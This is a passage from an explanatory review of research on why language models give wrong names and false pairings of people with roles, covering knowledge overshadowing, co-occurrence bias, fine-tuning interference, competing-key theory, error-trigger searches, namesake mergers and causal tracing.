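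The experiment doesn't show that role swaps are far more common than peer swaps, because its facts were random and no subject really resembled another. Accounting firms have similar clients, do similar work and appear in similar articles. If this brings their embeddings closer together, neighbours could cause a much larger share of the errors.

The experiment probably also exaggerates errors of relation. All 16 relations drew on the same 4,096 attributes, so an answer from the wrong relation was always the right type. In real text, a model that confused a man's birthplace with his occupation would have to give "dentist" as his birthplace, and it has plenty of other evidence against that. But the culprit, the witness and the reporter in a crime are all people, so a name from the wrong role still makes a sensible sentence.

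Deployed models have many layers instead of one, a name may take several tokens, and some facts appear thousands of times in the training data while others appear once. Deployed models may also store facts differently. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, so that the rest of the network had to store the facts, only 39% of errors had the right subject and wrong relation, compared with 84% in a model of similar accuracy with trainable embeddings. The theory also gives every subject its own embedding, so it doesn't cover namesakes, because the network receives identical tokens for their names.

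There is some evidence that real models hold attributes in a similar form. Ravfogel and colleagues used probes to predict the attribute from the subject's hidden state, using Wikipedia facts that three pretrained models knew. At the best layer, the probes were right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. The researchers have not yet tested whether pretrained models' mistakes fall into the same groups as the small models' mistakes.

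## Training experiments on frequent and rare associations

When a language model gets a name wrong, the name it gives is often better known than the right one. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of about 11,000 films, the performers of about 2,000 songs and the birthplaces of about 13,000 basketball players. They compared each wrong answer with the right one on two measures. *Popularity* is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page on the person or city. *Co-occurrence* is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention the answer together with the film, song or player.

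With ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers, depending on the subject, were more popular than the right answer, and 20% to 40% co-occurred more often than the right answer did. The table gives the range across the five open models.

| Share of wrong answers that | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| were more popular than the right answer | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
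| co-occurred more than the right answer | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

The popularity figures for films and songs are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that picked its wrong directors at random from the correct answers to other questions would also name someone more popular than the correct director about half the time. ChatGPT's few errors about films showed the opposite pattern, with the median wrong director having pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the median correct one. The basketball figures are clearer, but the open models got at most 13% of those questions right, and a large city is a sensible guess if you know nothing about the player.

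Most of the models' errors in naming a film's director look more like peer swaps than role swaps. For four of the five open models, the median wrong director shared no article with the film. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model may name the film's producer instead, which would resemble a role swap, but a producer usually appears in the same articles as the film.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found that models are biased towards words that often appear with the subject, even when another word is the correct answer. Their project page gives the hypothetical example of a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. Models also had difficulty recalling facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together, even after *fine-tuning* (further training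 on a smaller set of examples) that included those facts. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact itself.

These correlations have at least two explanations. A model may never have learned who directed an obscure film, and so guesses a famous director. Or it may have learned the right name but still answer with a more frequent one. Both produce the same wrong answer, and Ni and colleagues could not distinguish them because they could not inspect the training data. An experimenter who chooses the training data can rule out the first explanation.

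### How a frequent answer replaces a rare one

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models only on true statements and still got false combinations of them, an effect they call *knowledge overshadowing*. Their follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), describes a frequent set of m statements and a rare set of n statements. All the statements share some words, X_share. Each also has words of its own, x_a in the frequent set and x_b in the rare one, which determine whether the right answer is Y_a or Y_b.

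Suppose the training data contain 50 reports that Marsh was the culprit in a bribery scandal and one that Dunn was the whistleblower.

| | Frequent set | Rare set |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (X_share) | In the harbour bribery scandal, ___ was the | In the harbour bribery scandal, ___ was the |
| Distinguishing word | Marsh (x_a) | Dunn (x_b) |
| Answer | culprit (Y_a) | whistleblower (Y_b) |
| Statements | m = 50 | n = 1 |

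Overshadowing occurs when the model receives the shared words with "Dunn" and answers "culprit", even though no training sentence links Dunn to that word. A model that ignored the name would learn only how such sentences usually end, so it would answer "culprit" 50 times out of 51 (98%) for anybody. ChatGPT made the same role swap when it named Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had reported a bribery scandal, as a culprit in it.

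To measure the effect, the researchers divide one probability by another:

R = P(Y_a given X_share and x_b) ÷ P(Y_a given X_share and x_a)

If the model outputs "culprit" for Dunn 48% of the time and for Marsh 96% of the time, R is 0.48/0.96 = 0.5. Dividing by the rate for Marsh adjusts for models that have not properly learned the frequent answer either. R counts only errors in which the frequent answer replaces the rare one, so outputting "judge" for Dunn would not raise it.

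Two ratios describe how unequal the sets are. *Relative popularity* is P = m/n, here 50. *Relative length*, L, is the total number of tokens in the shared and distinguishing words, divided by the number in the distinguishing words. If each word is one token, the example has seven shared tokens and one for the name, so L = 8/1 = 8.

### Results of the training runs

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on artificial facts so that the models' existing knowledge wouldn't affect the results. One task paired made-up events with future dates, with one date much more common than another. The table shows R for this task.

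| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 24.0% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

The error rate rose with the imbalance between frequent and rare associations in every model. It also rose in tasks about where events took place, in tasks about people's gender, and in questions containing "not". The main advance over the correlations is that these experiments rule out missing information as the cause of the errors, because the models had trained on the facts they were asked about.

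For the 2025 paper, the researchers trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, changing one factor at a time. R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of relative popularity, relative length and model size. For popularity, the formula is

R = α × log(P/P_c)

where α sets the slope and P_c is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. Going from 5:1 to 10:1 should therefore add as many percentage points as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Zhang and colleagues used lines fitted to the random sentences to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%. If the true rate was 50%, an error of that size would be 4 points.

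The "law" is a useful approximation, but it cannot hold at every ratio because the line would eventually pass 100%. The earlier Llama-2 results also don't fit a straight line. A line between the first and last values would give about 56% at 25:1 and 63% at 50:1, but the measured values were 50% and 59%.

The effect of length especially matters for false pairings, because a surname takes only a few tokens while the description of a scandal may take hundreds. If the result carries over, adding detail about the scandal could make a model more likely to ignore which person the user asked about. The researchers saw something similar when they asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the physics thought experiment in which a cat may be alive or dead. GPT-4o gave the cat no chance of being alive when the question was brief, but a 50% chance when the question described the experiment at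 greater length and still said the cat was dead.

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as over-generalisation, in which the model learns the frequent pattern so well that it applies it to the exceptions. In the 2024 experiments, stronger weight decay, a setting that usually helps models generalise, also raised the rate of overshadowing. The mathematical support is less direct. They derive an upper limit on the model's error for the frequent set, which falls as m and L increase. One term in the limit is proportional to 1/√m, so a hundred times as many examples make that term ten times smaller. But the limit applies to how well the model learns about Marsh and sets no minimum on the errors about Dunn.

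### Do larger models make more of these errors?

Both overshadowing papers conclude that larger models are more prone to the effect. In the table above, Llama-2 7B is far worse than Pythia 410M, but these models differ in design and earlier training as well as size, so comparisons within the Pythia family are fairer. On random sentences in the 2024 paper, average R was between 77% and 79% for the four Pythia models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and 82% for the one with 2.8 billion. At 100:1, the smallest model did slightly worse than the largest, with an R of 96% against 93%.

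Larger models may be more likely to give the frequent answer when two sets of facts share most of their words, but they do not necessarily make more factual errors overall. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves with model size and with the frequency of the topic.

### Contrastive decoding

If the model has learned the rare fact but the frequent one wins, changing how it chooses its words may recover the right answer without any training. The 2025 paper proposes such a method, called CoDA. It hides one token of the question at a time and compares the probabilities for the next word. If hiding a token leaves the frequent answer about as likely as before, or makes it likelier, the model may be giving that token too little weight. CoDA then favours words that the hidden token makes more likely:

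score of a word = log P(word given the full question) − log P(word given the question with the token hidden)

Suppose the model completes the sentence about Dunn with these probabilities.

| Next word | With "Dunn" | With the name hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| culprit | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| whistleblower | 30% | 10% | 3 |

Subtracting logarithms ranks words in the same order as dividing the probabilities, so CoDA chooses "whistleblower", although "culprit" is twice as likely. This method risks choosing a word with a low probability. If "journalist" rose from 1% to 4%, its ratio would be 4 and CoDA would choose it over "whistleblower". CoDA excludes words with less than a hundredth of the top word's probability, but this wouldn't exclude "journalist". A separate rule covers words that are plausible only with the full question.

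The table compares CoDA with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. It shows the share of exactly correct answers.

| Test | Llama-2 7B, greedy | Llama-2 7B, CoDA | Mistral 7B, greedy | Mistral 7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing, random sentences | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| Overshadowing, dates of events | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| Proverbs with an unusual ending requested | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
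| Documents with a substituted answer | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |

The last test covers the other cause of false pairings, misreading the context. The model receives a passage in which another name replaces the right one, and it should answer from the passage. CoDA helped there too, but both models still got more than 70% of these questions wrong. On five general tests, Llama-2 gained 0.3 to 2.2 points on three and lost 1.5 and 1.8 points on the other two.

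The gains shrank as the imbalance grew, and the 2024 paper's version of the method had the same weakness. It reduced Llama-2's error rate on random sentences from 56.3% to 38.5% at an imbalance of 10:1, but only from 96.1% to 82.6% at 100:1. The method is therefore least likely to help someone like a whistleblower whom the press hardly mentioned.

Decoding can also only choose among words to which the model already gives a reasonable probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports the rank of the right answer's first token when Mistral and Qwen models were confidently wrong. The median rank was 5 or 6 for common facts and between 16 and 42 for obscure ones. For more than a third of the obscure facts, the right token was not in the top 100. A decoding method could recover few, if any, of those answers.

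### How learning new facts damages old ones

In the overshadowing experiments, the frequent and rare facts share words. Names that only resemble each other can also interfere. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, when they investigated why models get familiar facts wrong after learning new ones.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. As the model learned the unfamiliar facts, its accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy stayed high when they left out the unfamiliar facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. The researchers considered three explanations for it.

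- *Behaviour cloning.* Training on answers the model does not know teaches it to answer without relying on its knowledge. Any new facts should then do similar damage.
- *Capacity.* New facts take up limited space and displace old ones. Damage should be widespread and depend on the number of new facts.
- *Interference.* New facts alter the stored information about similar names. Damage should be greatest where the names are most alike.

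Researchers taught a language model that invented places were in real countries. The places had either names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. When there were a million new facts, accuracy on familiar facts fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. Neither behaviour cloning nor a simple shortage of space predicts that difference, because the number of facts and the type of answer were the same.

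The researchers then replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. They measured similarity to real cities by comparing hidden states before any fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means two states point in the same direction.

| Type of name (10,000 new facts) | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on familiar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
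| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage increased at each step. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the damage depended on how similar the subjects of the facts were, not on how similar their answers were.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece as an answer for Milan:

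change for Milan = learning rate × answer term × similarity of Bergadena and Milan

Suppose the first two factors multiply to 1, and Italy leads Greece by 0.5 as the answer for Milan. With a similarity of 0.7, Greece gains 0.7 and overtakes Italy, but with a similarity of 0.1, Italy stays ahead. A smaller lead is easier to overturn. This fits the main experiment, where facts the model had known less reliably lost about 21 points, compared with 13 for well-known ones.

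If the two cities were two accounting firms, the explanation would describe a peer swap. However, the accuracy figures show only how often the model stopped giving the right country for a real city, not how often it gave the country of a similar invented city instead.

The remedy is *self-distillation*. The researchers first train the model briefly on familiar facts and keep a frozen copy. They then teach it the new facts while penalising changes in its output probabilities relative to the copy. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising changes in the weights themselves worked much less well. Preserving the probabilities of just the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position was enough, whereas preserving those of 76 random tokens did not help. This suggests that the damage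 comes from competition among plausible answers.

A developer who wants to change only a model's style or format can more simply train the attention blocks and freeze everything else. This preserved 93% accuracy on familiar facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. On Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

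### From synthetic facts to real names

The experiments show that a model trained only on true statements can still produce false combinations, and that these errors increase when some associations are more frequent than others. Similar names can also cause a model to lose facts it had learned. The researchers controlled the training data, so these results are causal, but the data were much simpler than news.

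In one overshadowing task, five unrelated events all took place in Dubai and a sixth took place in Istanbul. The model could do well by learning to answer "Dubai" to any question of that form. Reports about Marsh would repeat one man's role in one scandal, but they would also give his job, employer and sentence, which could help a model tell him from Dunn. But if Dunn worked in the same office, those details would add to the text the two men share.

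Evidence from natural training data is thinner. In the overshadowing papers, researchers asked a handful of questions of OLMo, a model whose training data anyone can search. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the data and none of female ones, so the model may have had no female AI scientists to recall. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) finds that incomplete sequences of words in the question trigger some wrong answers, and that the same associations appear in OLMo's training data.

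Most of the models in this section have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the fine-tuning study used none above 8 billion. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. Each of its 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. When the models had to choose between the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge does not fully explain the errors in these models either.

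Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to very frequent associations in the training data. In their example, a question describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. Training text links that theory with Einstein so often that a model may choose him and ignore the "not". This is close to overshadowing, but the companies that built the models do not publish their training data, so the researchers could not check directly whether the models had followed the more frequent association. The questions also supplied both names, whereas a model asked who was behind a scandal has to recall a name itself.

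## Experiments that change the words of the question

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, asked a language model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician associated with the label Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, but the correct answer was Stewart, because only Clapton was associated with the All-Stars.

The clue about the record label fits both men. The researchers suggest that the training text may associate the label more strongly with Clapton, and that this outweighed the clue that ruled him out. One way to check this explanation is to remove the label from the question. If the label misled the model, "Stewart" should become more likely. Experiments of this kind work on real names and on models that others have already trained.

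### Choosing between similar scientists

Tong and colleagues took their theory and main set of questions from Hu and colleagues, and three people worked on both papers. The set, called ScientistQA, contains 2,925 choices between two similar scientists. To find similar pairs, Hu and colleagues removed the names from profiles based on Wikipedia and compared the embeddings of the remaining text. They then used Google's Gemini to write the questions. For each choice, two separate questions test whether the model knows the relevant fact about each scientist.

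The table shows how often the models chose the wrong name.

| Model | All questions | Questions where it knew both facts | With both profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
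| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |

The models could compare two scientists almost perfectly when given their profiles. Without the profiles, Claude with low thinking made 61% of its errors on questions where it knew both facts. Gemini's low error rates may be partly because it helped write the questions.

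Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from associations between a person and something specific, such as an award or an institution, rather than from fame in general.

### Two competing keys

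In this theory, a *key* is a feature of the question that brings up a particular association. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking. The short distance is a familiar key that leads to "walk", and it outweighs a less familiar key, which is that the car has to be at the car wash.

In the question about the musicians, one key leads from the record label to Clapton and the other from the All-Stars clue to Stewart. Tong and colleagues describe the competition with a formula for the odds (∝ means "is proportional to"):

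P(right answer) ÷ P(wrong answer) ∝ (strength of right key ÷ strength of wrong key) × (fit to right key ÷ fit to wrong key)

A key's strength is how common it was in the training text. Its fit is how closely that text associated it with the words of the question.

Suppose the wrong key is six times as strong as the right one, but the question fits the right key twice as well. If the two sides of the formula are equal, the odds on Stewart are 1/6 × 2 = 1/3, and the model names him 25% of the time. If removing the record label from the question makes it fit the right key twelve times as well as the wrong one, the odds become 1/6 × 12 = 2, and Stewart's share rises to 67%, even though the model has learned nothing new about either man.

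The formula combines Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, with some strong assumptions. It assumes that only two keys matter, that each leads reliably to its own answer, and that their strength and fit follow the frequencies in the training data. Because nobody can observe a key directly and few outsiders can count those frequencies, researchers have to judge the theory by its predictions.

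### Removing a keyword

The first prediction is that a few words strongly influence the answer. Tong and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using only questions where the model had learned both facts. They blanked one detail at a time, such as an award or a university, by replacing the embeddings of its tokens with the model's average embedding. On average, this changed the ratio of the two names' probabilities by a factor of about 1.6 per token, whether the original answer was right or wrong.

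Blanking an unrelated phrase of the same length had almost no effect on average, but effects in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so a typical unrelated phrase may have a larger effect than the average. Among the types of detail, education and positions held had the largest effects in the wrong answers, while the effect of occupation was too small to distinguish from zero.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether blanking a keyword moved the answer in the predicted direction. They selected 91 questions that the model had answered wrongly and that contained two keywords pulling strongly in opposite directions. The model then answered each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

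| Words blanked | Right name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| Keyword supporting the wrong name | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| Unrelated words of the same length | 38.0% | 60.1% |
| Keyword supporting the right name | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Unrelated words of the same length | 32.5% | 65.9% |
| Both keywords | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| Unrelated words of the same length as both | 27.7% | 70.4% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that particular words cause particular errors. Blanking the misleading keyword improved the model's answers, blanking the useful one made them worse, and blanking unrelated words had much smaller effects. Blanking both keywords was about as harmful as blanking the same amount of unrelated text. The effects are probably larger than they would be for ordinary errors, because the researchers chose questions with strong opposing keywords. Even with the misleading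 keyword blanked, the model gave the wrong name 45% of the time.

### Keywords tied to one person

A keyword could influence the answer even if the model didn't associate it with either scientist. To test for an association, the researchers had the model generate 20 descriptions of each scientist's awards, education and so on for each keyword. For questions the model had answered wrongly, the keyword appeared in 41.4% of the descriptions of the scientist whose profile contained it, and in 7.8% of the descriptions of the other scientist. For questions it had answered correctly, the figures were 38.5% and 6.5%.

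This result is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the keywords were details that distinguished one profile from the other. A model that had only learned who won which award would show the same difference.

The associations between keywords were about equally strong for right and wrong answers, so a strong association is not in itself a sign of error. Keywords conflicted more often when the answer was wrong, in 19.3% of pairs compared with 13.7% when it was right. For example, a model that strongly associates Deloitte with auditing needs that association to answer many questions correctly, but it becomes a problem when the question is about a company where Deloitte was the administrator.

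### Changing how often a fact appears in training

The theory also predicts that a key becomes stronger if the model sees it more often. Tong and colleagues tested this by further training three small models on 4,000 sentences about 100 invented people, arranged in pairs.

Anna and Ben stand for one pair of people, and North and South for the two institutes in their training sentences. At the most unequal setting, 28 sentences linked Anna with South and two linked her with North, and the numbers were reversed for Ben. At the equal setting, each person had two sentences for each institute. The test question gave biographies of both people and asked which of them matched a description. The right answer was always Anna, and both biographies named the same institute, so the institute could not help identify her.

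The researchers measured how much more the model leaned towards Ben when the shared institute was North than when it was South. A model that ignored the irrelevant institute would score zero.

| Model | Equal exposure | Most unequal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The numbers are differences in log probability per token, averaged over three training runs. The effect grew with the imbalance in all nine runs, although it was small in Llama. Because each run started from the same model and changed only the training sentences, the imbalance must have caused the shift. The experiments on overshadowing had shown that frequent associations can displace rare ones. Here a frequent association affected the choice even though the question contained all the facts needed to answer it.

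The paper gives the shift in preference but not how many answers it changed. The training adjusted only the last four layers and a final rescaling step of existing models, so the size of the effect may be different when a company trains a model from scratch.

### A two-stage detector

Strong keywords lead to both right and wrong answers, so a detector cannot identify the wrong ones just by looking for strong keywords. Tong and colleagues therefore remove the strongest keyword and look at what happens.

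In one of their examples, the model wrongly chose Peter Higgs over Stephen Hawking. The phrase "received an honorary doctorate" strongly supported Higgs, and without it the model chose Hawking. In another, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka, and removing the phrase that most supported him left the two candidates almost tied. Removing the most influential phrase may therefore replace a wrong answer with a right one that was already available, but it tends to produce uncertainty when the original answer was right.

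The detector works in four steps.

1. Divide the question into two-word pieces, blank each in turn, and measure how this changes the model's preference for its own answer over an alternative answer.
2. Delete the piece with the largest effect.
3. Divide up the shortened question and repeat the measurements.
4. Give the largest effects from both rounds, together with information from the model's hidden states, to a simple classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

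The table shows its AUROC for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions, DROP tests reading comprehension and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. For the last row, the researchers trained the detector on scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings without adjusting it.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
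| ScientistQA, both facts known | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.739 | 0.720 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DROP | 0.919 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| GSM8K | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.760 |
| Athletes, musicians and buildings | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.848 |

On the ScientistQA questions where Llama had learned both facts, methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers scored at most 0.593. The model often makes these errors with high confidence, so repeating the question does little to expose them. A fact-checking program given both scientists' full profiles scored 0.926, slightly better than the detector.

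Removing keywords accounts for only part of the 0.910. In a matched comparison, a classifier that used only the hidden states from the unaltered question reached 0.894. The removals helped more on new subjects, where adding the resulting changes in hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.896 for Llama and from 0.627 to 0.829 for Qwen. They may therefore help a classifier recognise errors about people unlike those it was trained on.

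The scores also don't fit the theory very well. The detector should work best when a misleading keyword overrides knowledge the model has. By the researchers' classification, such cases make up 57% of the errors on ScientistQA questions with known facts but only 11% on TriviaQA. Yet the detector did better on TriviaQA with all three models, so it evidently picks up other kinds of error as well.

The detector needs two candidate answers, which makes it hard to apply to false pairings. ScientistQA and TriviaQA supply a pair in which one answer is always right. For DROP and GSM8K, another language model made up the alternative. If a chatbot says that Deloitte audited Patisserie Valerie, the detector needs a second name to compare, and the user may not know who the real auditor was. Tong and colleagues tested a version that uses only the model's own answer. On ScientistQA questions with known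 facts, its AUROC was 0.866 for Llama, 0.736 for Mistral and 0.758 for Qwen. Both versions need access to the model's weights, so the public could not run either on a commercial search engine.

### Finding the words that bring an error back

The keyword experiments mainly covered details the researchers had chosen in advance, such as awards. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes a method that searches for any combination of words that triggers an error.

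In the paper's example, OLMo continues a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". It names Elton John, who was not born there. Elvis Crespo would have been correct. Adding a sentence that says the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely despite the word "never", because Elton John wrote songs for the film.

The trigger can consist of words that are far apart in the prompt, which the paper calls a *subsequence*. Its strength is

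Ψ = log [P(error given the trigger) ÷ P(error overall)]

If "Elton John" appears in 40% of outputs when the prompt contains the trigger and in 5% of all outputs, the trigger makes his name eight times as likely to appear, and Ψ is log 8, or about 2.1. A value of zero means the trigger makes no difference.

To find the trigger, the method creates 512 versions of the prompt by randomly replacing tokens with others that have similar embeddings. "Raymond" might become "Robert". It runs the model on every version and records whether the error appears. It then calculates Ψ for each token in the original prompt and keeps the best 20. Next it tries adding every other token to each of those 20, keeps the best 20 combinations, and repeats this step to build longer triggers.

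If certain words trigger an error, they should bring back the same error in a different text. The researchers used their method to select half of each prompt, then replaced the rest in four ways, ranging from random tokens to sentences written by ChatGPT. They did the same with the words chosen by standard methods, which score the importance of each token separately. The table shows how often the original error returned.

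| Task | Llama 70B, new method | Llama 70B, best standard method | OLMo 7B, new method | OLMo 7B, best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.0% | 4.9% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Questions about US senators | 42.9% | 11.1% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| Average of seven tasks | 46.5% | 19.8% | 42.5% | 27.5% |

For this test, the researchers chose the prompts whose errors recurred most often, so the method would probably do worse on an error that appears once in a hundred answers.

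One example resembles a false pairing, but with a paper instead of a person. The researchers gave GPT-4o a link to a scientific paper and asked for a summary. It described a different, much better-known paper about a training method called Adam. GPT-4o gave the same title when they surrounded parts of the link with nonsense, or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, so the error did not require a request for a summary.

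Because OLMo's training data is public, the researchers could search it for the source of such associations. They searched about 400 million documents and calculated what share of those containing a trigger also contained the wrong output. Triggers with a higher share tended to reproduce the error more often, with a correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). A document can contain two names without connecting them, and a correlation does not prove that these documents taught OLMo the error. But the result comes from a model's real training data, and it agrees with the experiment on invented people, where the researchers controlled the frequencies.

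### When a shared name merges two people

The experiments so far concern people with different names. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) provide controlled evidence on namesake mergers, using historical records from the Mongol world. These records often spell one person's name in several ways and also include different people with the same name, such as two called Oghul Qaimish.

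Five models judged whether the two records in each of 108 pairs referred to the same person, which was true for half of the pairs. The models received only the names, only a short description of each person (such as dates, family and office), or both. They could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". The table shows the share of correct answers, counting "ambiguous" as wrong.

| Model | Names only | Descriptions only | Both |
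|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4% | 87.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5% | 80.6% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6% | 92.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 94.4% | 88.0% |

The GPT and Gemini models scored badly on names alone because they usually answered "ambiguous", which was often sensible. Five of the pairs were different people with identical names, so comparing names could not tell them apart. When the five models saw only the names, none of their 25 judgements on these pairs was correct. When they also saw descriptions, 24 were correct and one was "ambiguous".

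Qwen3-8B did worse with names and descriptions together than with descriptions alone. All 13 of its errors with the names included were false mergers. In ten of them, it had correctly answered "different" from the descriptions alone but switched to "same" when the names were restored. In four of those ten, it noted in its written explanation that details such as the people's roles or dates conflicted, but still answered "same".

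Because the descriptions stayed the same, the names must have contributed to these mergers. The evidence that names make Qwen worse overall is less certain, because restoring them also corrected three errors, and the difference between ten new errors and three corrections could plausibly be chance (p = 0.09). The other four models improved with the names and made no false mergers when they had both names and descriptions.

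Larger models may also merge namesakes under conditions that Chen and Zhang did not test. Chen and Zhang asked directly whether two records referred to the same person, kept the records apart, and included only pairs with enough evidence to decide. When someone searches for Ashley MacIsaac, the software has to detect, without being asked, that its pages may describe two men. Lindsay and Johnson's experiment on human memory suggests that the wording of the question could matter here too. A test closer to a real search would give models mixed pages about two namesakes, ask for a biography, and then repeat the request with the names in one set of pages changed.

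### From words to parts of the network

These methods can identify words in a prompt that help cause an error, but they are less useful when the prompt contains little to change. Martin Bernklau typed only his own name into Copilot, so the misleading words were probably in the pages it retrieved, which he could not see or edit. If a model is given only a name and answers from its weights, there may be no misleading words to remove.

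Even when we know which words lead to the error, the fault could be in several parts of the network. In the question about the musicians, an attention block might give too much weight to "Warner Bros. Records", or a feed-forward block might associate the label too strongly with Clapton. The network might also lose the information that rules Clapton out before it produces a name. Removing the label's name from the question could help in all three cases, but a developer would have to change a different part of the model to correct each one.

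## Where the error arises inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can change one hidden state, leave the rest alone and see whether the answer changes, as the keyword experiments did with the words of a question. The first studies of this kind traced correct answers, because it is hard to say where recall went wrong without knowing how it normally works.

### Causal tracing

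*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced *causal tracing*, which many later studies have adapted. The method runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
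2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved hidden state, at one layer and one token.

If putting back a single state makes "Seattle" likely again, that state must carry information about the building that the model needs. The size of this recovery is the state's indirect effect:

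indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 70% in the clean run, 10% with noise, and 40% with noise and one state restored. The noise lowered the probability by 60 percentage points, and restoring the state raised it by 30, which is half the loss.

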